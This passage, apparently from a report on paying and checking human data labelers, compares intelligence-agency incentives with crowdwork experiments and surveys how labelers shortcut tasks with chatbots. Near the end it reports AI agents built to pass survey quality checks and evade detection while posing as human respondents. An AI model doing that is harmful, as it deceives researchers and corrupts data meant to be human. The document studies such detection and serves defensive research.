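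This testimony comes from Gerecht, a critic who wanted to remake the service, and because the files are secret, no outsider can count how many recruitments were real. Gerecht claims more broadly that the directorate performed poorly against every "hard target" of the Cold War, meaning closed states and organizations. For this claim, Gerecht relied on former officers of the Soviet division, who said that all the important Soviet agents had been walk-ins, people who volunteered. The WMD Commission names the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky and the Polish colonel Ryszard Kuklinski as two great successes of the period, and both had approached the West themselves.

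But this doesn't prove exaggeration. Recruiting a Soviet colonel was extremely hard, and even an honest service with excellent incentives might have had to wait for volunteers. American intelligence did fail to detect large-scale double-agent operations run by Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union. An officer whose promotion depends on having agents has little reason to look for such deception, although the Commission blamed these failures on poor vetting rather than on promotion.

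### Noise and the people who read it

A long tradition in the study of intelligence would put much less weight on collectors and their rewards. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised a government that had broken Japan's diplomatic code. Wohlstetter found many signals, or pieces of evidence that pointed to the attack. In one, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of ships in the harbor by area. But Tokyo also wanted information about other ports, and much of the other evidence pointed to sabotage or to an attack in Southeast Asia or on the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter called this competing material noise, and the signals stand out from it now because we know the attack happened.

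Richard Betts went further in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), arguing that in the best-known failures, the people who gathered raw information had seldom made the decisive mistake. Leaders had made it more often, by ignoring warnings or fitting them to what they already expected. Betts also doubted that reforms could do much, because each has its own drawbacks. An agency that lowers its threshold for warnings will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and leaders who have heard many false alarms stop listening. Betts concluded that such failures are inevitable.

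Much of the Iraq case fits Betts's argument. Analysts took evidence against their theory as proof that Iraq was hiding things well. When Iraq said it had bought aluminum tubes for rockets, they treated this as a cover story for a nuclear program, even though the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as rocket tubes Iraq had declared in 1996. Better rewards for collectors would not have prevented this reasoning.

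Still, rewards affect how much noise there is. Suppose 100 reports arrive each week, 10 of them important, and an analyst has time to read 50, chosen more or less at random. The analyst will see about 5 of the important ones. If a quota doubles the number of reports without adding any important ones, the analyst will see 2 or 3. No change in incentives would have removed the noise before Pearl Harbor, which came mostly from a confusing world, but an agency that rewards volume adds noise it could have avoided.

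### Judging the reasoning or the result

If counting reports works badly, an agency can instead judge its people on whether they turned out to be right (outcome accountability) or on how they reached their conclusions (process accountability). Process accountability covers which sources they checked, what alternatives they considered and how sure they claimed to be.

When outcomes are few and partly a matter of luck, they are a poor guide to how well an analyst reasons. An analyst who insisted in 2002, on a hunch, that Iraq had no biological weapons would have looked better a year later than one who weighed the evidence carefully and put the chance that it had them at 60%. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that having to answer to someone makes people think harder only under particular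 conditions. It works best if people know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they can't guess, and which cares about accuracy and about how they reason. If they know what the audience thinks, they tend to shift their own views toward it, which should worry any agency whose reports go to a president with known views.

Later evidence is more favorable to judging people by outcomes. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand volunteers in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Forecasters held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew with time. Those held accountable for reasoning shared more useful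 knowledge, which made its readers more accurate. Holding forecasters accountable for both produced some of each benefit.

Feedback probably explains the difference. Tournament questions have clear answers that arrive within weeks or months, so luck evens out over many of them and forecasters can learn from their mistakes. An officer who reports a rumor about a secret laboratory may wait years to learn whether it was true, or never find out. Process accountability suits that work better, but it can become a matter of filling in forms. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers also warned in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011) that critics who blame an agency for missing an attack, and later for imagining a threat, push it back and forth between two kinds of error without making it more accurate.

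### How far the comparison with AI data goes

A developer can misread a large number of labels in the same way that readers misread Curveball's reports. The average worker on Anthropic's feedback platforms supplied thousands of exchanges, so each person's habits appear again and again. Statisticians estimate how many independent records a pile of related ones is worth with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

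Here n is the number of records, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two of them. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers, and asks one labeler who slightly favors long answers, so that ρ is 0.1. A hundred labels from that person are worth about 9 independent ones, and a thousand are worth about 10, so the extra 900 cost money but add almost no information. Many labelers who all rely on the same chatbot would cause the same problem, and it would be harder to notice because the labels would come from different people.

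Bad labels are similarly hard to recall. A developer that discovers a labeler invented answers can delete that person's labels only if it has kept track of who wrote each one, and vendors that supply the labels can make this hard. Deleting the labels also doesn't undo what a model has already learned from them, so the developer may have to train the model again. The analysts who went on using the exile's report presented a similar problem.

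However, labels are much easier to test than intelligence. The DIA couldn't interview Curveball, whereas a developer can show the same pair of answers to five people who have never met, or slip in a question whose answer it knows. It can also change how it pays half its labelers and compare the results within days.

A single error can also do more harm in intelligence work than in labeling. Analysts read reports one at a time, and one convincing liar, Curveball, helped make the case for the Iraq War. Training combines thousands of labels, so random mistakes partly cancel out and one careless labeler may do little harm, though mistakes in the same direction don't cancel. Most careless labelers also only want to save time, whereas Curveball told a consistent story and Iraq had deceived inspectors before.

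Red-teamers and monitors resemble intelligence officers more than labelers do, because they submit fewer reports and someone reads the important ones individually. Monitors also face Betts's problem of false alarms. But a developer can quickly rerun a red-teamer's attack to check whether it works, while no analyst could check a rumor about a truck in the Iraqi desert that way.

Reports officers were also paid differently from many labelers. They had salaries and careers, and the number of reports they wrote was one of several influences on their work, whereas a labeler paid per comparison earns more with each one. This suggests that volume rewards may distort labeling more than they distorted reporting at fusion centers, but the intelligence record can't show by how much, because no agency in it gave quotas to some officers and not to others.

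## Does paying online workers more, or differently, improve their work?

Researchers can test this by paying randomly chosen groups of online workers differently for the same task. Many of these experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small sums. The buyer approves or rejects each finished task. If the buyer rejects it, the worker isn't paid and their approval rating, which serves as their reputation on the site, falls.

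### Higher pay, more work

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts of Yahoo Research published an experiment in which people put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order. Participants earned one of three rates of pay and could choose how much to do. According to a Penn Gazette report on a lecture by Watts, people who were paid more did more work but no more accurately, and those who were already doing it badly handed in more bad work. Mason and Watts argued that people who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no extra reason to try hard.

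Buyers who want a large job done quickly can reasonably pay more per item, as long as accuracy doesn't fall, but higher pay is a poor way to get more careful work.

Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) asked Mechanical Turk workers to count malaria parasites in pictures of blood. Higher pay again didn't improve accuracy, but workers were more accurate when they thought the task would help others. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired about 2,500 workers to label medical images and found that knowing the work had a good purpose didn't significantly improve accuracy. Workers who knew they were marking tumor cells for medical researchers did label more images than those who knew nothing about the purpose. A third group, who heard that the researchers would throw the labels away, labeled as many images as those who knew nothing, but less accurately. An AI labeler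 such as Katya, who never learned which company would use her work, is most like the workers who knew nothing about the purpose.

Bonuses for accuracy also looked disappointing. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen social and financial schemes, most of which made little difference. Only one of the four schemes that tied pay to the quality of answers clearly improved accuracy. It took money away from workers who disagreed with others. But the bonus at stake was only 3 cents on a task that paid 30 cents.

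### When a bonus helps

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, suspected that such results depended on the size of the bonus and on the task. They paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, to which they had added 20 spelling mistakes. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. These workers found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than workers who were offered no bonus. Workers who got the extra dollar regardless of what they found did about as well, but they cost $1.50 each, compared with an average of 97 cents for workers offered the conditional bonus.

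In a later round, a bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect, and raising it from 50 cents to $1 added only a little. These results could explain why Shaw, Horton and Chen saw so little effect from a 3-cent bonus, and why a different team found no difference between bonuses of 4 to 32 cents on a task that paid 1 cent. Even the smallest of those bonuses was four times the basic pay, and the team had no group without a bonus for comparison. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide for researchers who pay people to make decisions with AI help, also warns that a large bonus may not improve the work, and recommends testing the amount on a small group first.

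Ho and colleagues then offered a $1 bonus on three other tasks. They used the time people spent as a rough measure of effort.

| Task | Workers | Did people who took longer do better? | Did the bonus help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 1,000 | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes per extra minute | Yes |
| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of pictures | 800 invited | Yes, by 0.17 pairs per extra minute | Yes |
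| Copying out handwriting | 220 | No clear link | Hardly |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No clear link | No |

Workers without a bonus already copied 95% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. Workers transcribing audio got only about 75% of the words right, but probably couldn't make out the rest however hard they listened. Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if people can do it better by trying harder, and think bonuses work mainly on such tasks. An earlier review of 74 laboratory studies found much the same. But this evidence comes from only four tasks, and time spent is an imperfect measure of effort, because people who are good at proofreading may also be more patient.

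Ho and colleagues advise buyers to run a small trial at fixed pay, check whether slower workers do better, and offer a bonus only if they do. This advice is hard to follow for preference comparisons, which usually have no right answers. In the deposit example, looking up the landlord law would surely improve a labeler's choice, so effort helps. But the developer can't pay a bonus for a better choice without some way to recognize one. When *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* offered 90 people a bonus for comparing chatbot answers well, it had to rely on a few questions with known answers.

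### What workers expect to happen to bad work

Higher flat pay improved the proofreading but not the sorting of traffic pictures. Ho and colleagues attribute the improvement to workers treating even a fixed payment as something they might lose. To test this, they promised half of the proofreaders the basic 50 cents for finding a single mistake, and put the first mistake near the top of the article. Among workers with no bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than the others. Fear of rejection thus seems to have improved the proofreading at least as much as a $1 bonus.

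The promise may also have made workers think the buyer wanted less. In another round, some workers could earn the bonus by finding 5 mistakes, and others by finding 25% of the mistakes that other workers found. The article contained 20 mistakes, so the two targets were almost the same, but workers with the percentage target found 1.9 more mistakes on average.

Ho and colleagues write a worker's expected benefit from work of quality q as

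U(q) = p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the basic payment, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the worker's cost of effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses of how likely each payment is for work of quality q. The worker chooses the q that makes U largest.

Suppose a labeler can do a comparison carefully or carelessly, and would need an extra 40 cents for the added effort of doing it carefully to be worthwhile. The numbers in this example are invented.

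| What the labeler expects | Extra income from care | Worth the effort? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 per comparison. The buyer accepts 98% of careful work and 90% of careless work | 8 cents | No |
| $2 per comparison, with the same chances | 16 cents | No |
| $1 per comparison. The buyer accepts 98% of careful work but only 50% of careless work | 48 cents | Yes |
| As in the first row, plus a $1 bonus that goes to 80% of careful work and 30% of careless work | 58 cents | Yes |
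| As in the first row, plus a $1 bonus that goes to 55% of careful work and 50% of careless work | 13 cents | No |

Doubling the flat rate does little to improve the work when labelers expect the buyer to accept almost everything. A bonus also has little effect if it depends on a check that barely separates good work from bad.

Ho and colleagues think earlier researchers had either used tasks that were easy to do well or given instructions that made clear what workers had to do to get paid. The number of tasks each worker could do is probably as important. Ho and colleagues let each person do a task only once, so a worker who wanted to earn the higher pay could only do that one task better. Mason and Watts let people do more tasks, and they did. Most AI labelers can also take on more tasks, so higher flat pay per item is more likely to make them do more items than to make them work more carefully,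 unless they believe that somebody will reject poor work.

### Rules and bonuses for labelers

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, compared the effect of a bonus with that of better instructions. They recruited 307 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and had each person judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were free of barriers for wheelchair users. One group had only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. Another had precise rules, which allowed no steps and no curb above 2 centimeters, and required a handrail on every ramp. A third had the rules with some details missing. About half of each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of a basic £4.50 if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were right. The paper's subtitle refers to "higher pay", but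 the experiment tested only this bonus for accuracy, not a higher flat rate.

The bonus raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, and people who could earn it spent 27% longer on each picture. Compared with the general standard, precise rules raised accuracy from 74.9% to 85.6%, and people took 15% longer. Over 100 pictures, the bonus produced about two more right answers for 67 seconds of extra work, while the rules produced about eleven more for 39 seconds. The rules helped most with the harder pictures. People recognized 60% of the entrances that had barriers when they used the general standard, and 76% when they used the rules. An AI trained on labels made with the general standard might learn to overlook barriers.

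The effect of the bonus was statistically significant only among people who had the full rules, whose accuracy reached 86.7%. People who don't know what counts as a barrier can't improve much by trying harder. The bonus also gave people little reason to improve slightly. Raising accuracy from 78% to 80% raises the chance of getting at least 8 of 10 answers right from about 62% to about 68%, which added only about 18 pence to a person's expected bonus.

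The comparison was somewhat unfair to participants without the full rules, because the researchers used those rules to decide which answers were right. A participant who accepted a gentle ramp without a handrail lost a point under a rule they had never seen. Laux and colleagues reply that people who had the rules still made mistakes, and that nobody wants a variety of opinions about accessibility. This defense is reasonable for judging building entrances but not for preference comparisons. A rule such as "choose the shorter answer" would make labelers agree more, but only because the developer had told them what to prefer.

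### By the hour or by the item

*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement among labelers, recommends fair hourly rates, partly because some items take much longer than others. It suggests basing the rates on how long people actually take. But if a developer times people who are paid per item, it will measure how long the task takes in a hurry and base the hourly rate on that.

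A higher hourly wage doesn't necessarily improve the work either. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra on oDesk, a marketplace for longer online jobs. People who accepted a job at $4 an hour did no better than people who accepted it at $3. People who accepted it at $3 and then learned they would get $4 did better than both groups, perhaps out of gratitude. Ho and colleagues tried a surprise bonus on a task of spotting differences between pictures and didn't find the same effect. Their task took about nine minutes and the oDesk job took three hours, so gratitude may need more time to affect the work. Even if surprise raises help, a company can't keep using them on the same workers, who would come to expect them.

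Paying for a completed set may be better than paying for each piece. Mason and Watts compared the two in another experiment, and workers paid only for completed sets did better work for less money. In a 2025 critique of paid data collection, Santy and colleagues cite this result as one of their reasons to doubt payment per task. A set can still contain careless answers, so the developer has to define "complete" in a way that a careless worker can't satisfy.

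Some projects add a competitive bonus to a fixed wage. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of how well AI agents do office work, also timed people on the same tasks. It paid them a daily salary and gave the top quarter 1.5 times as much, as a reward for working efficiently. Workers whose first attempt failed a quality check got no points for that task and had to correct it. This makes rushing riskier, but the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't check every detail. The bonus may also have distorted the measured times, because people competing for extra pay probably work faster than they would on an ordinary office day. A similar mix of wage and output bonus lowered quality in the Fujian factories, although inspection there was much lighter.

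None of these experiments randomly assigned hourly or per-item pay to people who compare chatbot answers. Developers could easily run such an experiment and check the quality of the labels, for example by having experts relabel a few hundred pairs from each group.

### Can money drive out better motives?

A more basic objection to all these schemes is that paying people may itself spoil the data. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025; also known as *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*) defines good data largely by how natural it is. People edit Wikipedia or answer questions on Reddit because they enjoy it or care about the subject, and what they write shows how people really think and talk.

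Santy and colleagues argue that paid workers gradually come to see the work as something they do for money, lose interest in it and look for ways to finish faster. The platform responds with more rewards and tighter control, which makes them even less interested. Dividing the work into tiny, repetitive pieces makes the problem worse because workers can't see what their piece is for. Chatbots then give bored workers an easy way to avoid the task.

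Psychologists call it the overjustification effect when an outside reward displaces people's own reasons for doing something. The best-known evidence comes from a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Some expected a reward for drawing, some got one as a surprise and some got nothing. Later, when there was no reward, the children who had expected one spent less of their free time drawing than the others did. The pictures they had drawn for the reward were also slightly worse.

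But those children already liked drawing, and few people would compare answers about rental deposits for fun. Laux and colleagues cite several research reviews that agree that pay improves performance on dull tasks but disagree about interesting ones. Rogstadius and colleagues looked for the same displacement among online workers and instead found that pay and a good cause reinforced each other. There is better evidence that very small rewards can do harm. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. Students offered a tiny payment for right answers did worse than those offered nothing, while those offered a larger payment did better.

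The danger is probably greater for work that people might enjoy or take pride in. A former content writer who composes ideal answers may care about the writing itself, and a strict time target could turn it into a chore. Santy and colleagues don't test whether this happens to paid labelers over months, though that part of their argument matters most to AI developers.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) suggests that the right reward can make paid writing more human. For the experiment, Jo and Raghavan paid 200 people to write short stories and 400 to write advertisements for a camera. Half of each group could use a chatbot. Some writers could win a bonus for being more original than the others, and the rest could earn one for technical quality.

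Among people writing advertisements with the chatbot, those rewarded for originality produced more varied texts than those rewarded for quality on six of seven measures. They also kept less of the chatbot's wording. For the typical writer in the originality group, 67% of the three-word sequences in the finished text came from the chatbot, compared with 87% in the quality group. The originality group's texts were somewhat weaker technically, and still less varied than those of people who wrote alone. The stories showed a similar pattern, but the difference in variety was not statistically significant.

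Jo and Raghavan changed more than the reward, however. They told story writers in the originality group that they were in a competition with thousands of entries, and those in the quality group that they were starting a writing class. Only the best entries could win the originality bonus, while everyone who met the standard got the quality bonus. The experiment also had no unpaid group, so it can't show whether money displaced other motives. But it is still evidence that people who work for a reward don't always let a chatbot do the writing.

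### Games and volunteers

Santy and colleagues would like developers to rely less on paying for individual tasks and more on activities that people choose for themselves. Games are their main example. In the ESP Game, released in 2004, two players saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same word for it. Thousands of people played, producing millions of labels that helped Google improve its image search. Researchers have since collected sketches through a drawing game and conversations between people building things together in Minecraft. Such conversations would be hard to get by paying for them, because people behave differently when they are paid to talk to a stranger.

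Products that people already use can also supply data. A robot vacuum cleaner records the layout of a room while it cleans, without extra work from its owner. Santy and colleagues concede that nobody could build such products just to collect data, but chatbot developers already have a product that people use. But a tenant who believes in a law that the chatbot invented won't report the error, so the developer will learn little about mistakes that users can't see.

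The astronomy website Zooniverse and the protein-folding game Foldit have kept volunteers interested in serious work for years. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues compared volunteers with paid workers on a difficult task. They found that the two groups can perform comparably if the task is well designed, and that buyers can use pay to trade quality for speed.

Santy and colleagues know of no game that has supplied machine learning with data over a long period. Good games are hard to make, and a fun game may not produce the labels a developer needs. The players may also differ in age or culture from a chatbot's users, which matters when the data are supposed to represent what people in general prefer.

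Fair payment is another problem. If a company earns money from what players produce, it arguably owes them a share, but Santy and colleagues worry that promising one in advance would make the game feel like work. They suggest rewarding players afterwards. That requires a lot of trust, which some online contributors have already lost. When users of the programming site Stack Overflow learned that others were profiting from their answers, some changed or deleted them.

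Developers also need many labels that nobody would produce for fun. Someone has to check whether each citation in 500 legal memos exists, or read disturbing conversations to decide which ones a filter should have stopped. A lawyer may enjoy arguing about an interesting case on a forum, but developers need opinions on dull cases too, often by a deadline. Volunteers choose what to work on and when to stop, so developers will probably have to keep paying for this kind of work.

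## How do labelers save effort, and how common is it?

A labeler who has to compare 500 pairs of answers about rental deposits can save effort by clicking without reading, choosing the answer that looks better at a glance, writing from a template, accepting whatever a machine suggests, or pasting the task into a chatbot. Each shortcut leaves different traces in the data, so a check that catches one can miss another.

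### Clicking without reading

The simplest shortcut is to click the same button every time. If the platform decides at random which answer to show as A, a careful labeler will choose A about half the time, and almost always between 35 and 65 times in 100 comparisons. A labeler who chose it 100 times wasn't reading. Random clicking passes this test, but the developer may detect it from the timing, or by showing the same pair again with the answers swapped. A random clicker will pick a different answer the second time about half the time. Careful people also change their minds about close calls, so a developer needs many repeated pairs before accusing anyone. Like the coin tosses described earlier, random clicks pull every result toward an even split without favoring any kind of answer.

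Researchers used to blame bots for much of the worst data. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2022 paper in which researchers believed that fewer than 3% of the responses in their sample came from humans. More recent papers attribute most bad answers to people.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. The quality of human answers depended heavily on the type of platform, and this mattered several times more than AI agents or help from chatbots. Platforms that recruit and manage their own participants did best. They also cost the least once the researchers counted only good answers. Prolific, which is one of these platforms, paid for the study, according to Retraction Watch's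 *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

### Judging by appearance

A labeler can also skim both answers and choose the longer or more confident one. Suppose the longer answer is better 60% of the time. A labeler who always picks it is right as often as the quick labeler in the earlier example, but the mistakes are more harmful. The quick labelers' mistakes were unrelated, so combining enough of their votes could correct them. If forty people all choose the longer answer, they make the same mistakes, and combining their votes still gives the right answer only 60% of the time. Their perfect agreement can also be mistaken for a sign of quality.

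To detect labelers who pick the longer answer without judging its quality, a developer can check how well length alone predicts each person's choices, or add pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better. The first method can wrongly flag people who actually prefer detail, because their records look similar to those of people who only look at length. This similarity also makes it hard to tell how common the shortcut is.

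### Writing from a template

Labelers who are asked to write something can save effort by reusing a formula. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found formulas throughout SNLI, a large dataset for teaching computers to reason about sentences. Workers had read a photo caption and written three sentences: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that couldn't be. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the sentence that might be true added that she was providing for her family, and the false one simply said she was not taking money.

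Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program to guess which kind a sentence was without the caption. The program was right 67% of the time, while always guessing the most common kind would have been right 34% of the time. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it was right about 53% of the time. It could do this because true sentences often used vague words such as "animal", and sentences that might be true often gave a purpose. False ones often used words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", since sleep contradicts almost any activity in a photo. They also often mentioned cats, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

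The workers probably used these formulas to write faster, but some may have been trying to follow the example in the instructions. That example described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors", and added a purpose, "to catch a stick", to make a sentence that might be true.

Individual writers also have their own habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets, including OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. One of its 84 writers had written 24% of the questions, and a language model could identify that person's work fairly reliably. Geva and colleagues then tested a model on questions by small groups of writers whose work was not in its training data. Its accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on randomly selected questions. When they moved some of a prolific writer's questions into the training data, accuracy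 on that writer's remaining questions rose quickly, so the questions weren't simply harder.

Even careful writers can have a recognizable style, so a developer that tests a model only on questions by the people who wrote its training data may overestimate how much the model has learned. Testing it on questions by other writers avoids this. To look for templates, a developer can remove the information a task should require and see whether a program still gets the answer right.

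### Accepting a machine's suggestion

Some labeling tools show a suggestion from a language model and ask a person to confirm or correct it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels. They had 410 people choose themes for quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, the quotes came from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccines. Five people tagged each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

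People's themes overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when they worked without suggestions and by 81% to 87% when they could see GPT-4's suggestions. Full agreement among the five people rose from 8% to 38% when the tool highlighted the suggested themes in advance. The group found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes without suggestions and in 19 with them, so a health department using the assisted labels would have got a different idea of why people chose to be vaccinated.

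These labelers don't seem to have been lazy. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quote with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 seconds without them, though the version with suggestions included an extra question. They failed checks of basic understanding no more often with suggestions than without, and most groups with suggestions felt they understood the task better. An honest person can easily adopt a plausible suggestion, especially when a quote could reasonably fit several themes.

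So timing won't reveal the problem. A developer can hide the suggestions on a random part of the work and compare the results. Without such a comparison, it may badly overrate its model. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

### Pasting the task into a chatbot

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) looked for chatbot use on Mechanical Turk in June 2023. The researchers paid workers $1 to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. Horta Ribeiro and West had used the same task in a 2019 study, which gave the team 128 good summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed. They generated 320 more with ChatGPT and trained a program to tell the two kinds apart. The program was right 99% of the time on summaries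 it had not seen, while a general detector recognized only 6 of 10 ChatGPT summaries.

The new task produced 46 usable summaries from 44 workers. The program classified 21 of them (46%) as written by ChatGPT at a 50% confidence threshold, and 15 (33%) at a 98% threshold. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 20% to 61%.

Veselovsky and colleagues also recorded keystrokes to check the program's classifications. Workers typed five summaries entirely by hand, and the program correctly classified all five as human. Workers pasted something into the other 41, but pasting alone is weak evidence of ChatGPT use because they often pasted phrases from the abstract itself. Of the 13 pasted summaries that had least in common with the abstract, the program attributed 10 to ChatGPT. The team chose a task that was tedious for people and easy for a chatbot,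 so these figures shouldn't be applied to all online work.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task with 161 people on Prolific and again estimated that about a third used a chatbot (*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, 2025). They then assigned another 720 people to nine versions of the task to test ways of preventing this. With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6% used a chatbot. The share fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked people not to use one and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. Asking people to use their own words made little difference.

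Preventing chatbot use also had drawbacks. People asked directly not to use a chatbot wrote summaries that kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. Blocking copying and pasting removes one of the best ways to catch chatbot use. Researchers can't rely on confessions instead, since only 11 of the 31 people caught by the team's strictest test admitted using a chatbot.

Blocking pasting can also lead some people to give useless answers instead of using a chatbot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) blocked pasting in a Mechanical Turk survey about drones and privacy. At least 27.5% of participants still seem to have used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about combining data.

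### From 1% to 84%

Estimates of chatbot use vary widely. In addition to the version that blocked pasting, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey without restrictions on two platforms. They flagged people who repeatedly pasted text from elsewhere or admitted using a chatbot. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed chatbot use more directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the chats to the times when each person was working.

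| Study | Platform | Work examined | Share with chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023 | Mechanical Turk | 46 summaries | 33% to 46% |
| Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025 | Prolific | 161 summaries | 33% to 35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific | 50 surveys | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk | 49 surveys | 84% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | 712,930 submissions | 1% |

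The platform explains part of the difference. In Xu and Malkin's study, about 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants connected from closely related internet addresses, compared with none of the Prolific participants. Some of the Mechanical Turk participants may have been working together, or one person may have been using several accounts.

How often workers use a chatbot also depends on the task. Sehgal and colleagues counted work from more than 127,000 studies of all kinds, many of which probably didn't need enough writing to make a chatbot useful. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but few did so often. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted work, or more than 200 submissions each. The researchers saw no increase in assisted work over more than three years. They may have missed some cases, because they only had ChatGPT histories and about three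 quarters of the workers regularly used other AI services too. On the other hand, people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average Prolific worker.

A developer with a small project therefore can't rely much on the 1% average, because the project may have no heavy chatbot users or one who supplies hundreds of labels. Workers also risked almost nothing by using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions clearly forbade AI and they had made a payment decision.

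Preference comparisons may be especially hard to protect from chatbot use. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or short exact answers, but Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended answers. A labeler who asks a chatbot which reply is better and then clicks A hasn't pasted anything into the form. The developer could still notice that the labeler's choices closely match a popular chatbot's, or that the labeler copied the two replies, although taking a screenshot would avoid the copying.

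Researchers often rely on weaker clues, such as speed. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed chatbot use, and 28 of those 44 mentioned unusually fast work as a sign. But speed alone is a poor test. Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users were slower than everyone else, with a median of about 10 minutes compared with 6, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the summary experiments, people who admitted using a chatbot were about 22% faster.

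### Agents that work alone

An AI agent can complete an entire survey while its owner does something else. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that passed 99.8% of quality checks in 6,000 trials. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that passing a survey's checks is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

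Evidence about how many agents are answering surveys is mixed. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues detected them in 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer from other platforms. Most of the suspicious responses looked more like they came from old-fashioned scripts than from language models. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody outside Prolific could verify these results, because the company hadn't let other researchers examine its detector. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) used different tests on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

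The cost of AI agents no longer does much to deter labelers from using them. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on a survey that had paid people £0.75. Three ran on the researchers' own computer for little more than the price of electricity, and one that used a commercial model cost 4 cents per survey. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine. Their written answers differed most clearly from people's, so a developer could ask labelers to explain some of their choices in writing. But the agents used models that are now outdated, and newer ones may write more like people.

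Asking for human answers stopped some agents from completing a survey. Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to complete their drone survey. Google's Gemini agent always refused. Anthropic's Claude agent often completed the ordinary version but refused all 30 times when the survey asked people not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed that version 7 times out of 30, and each time declined to promise that it would not use AI.

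### Spam on a commercial project

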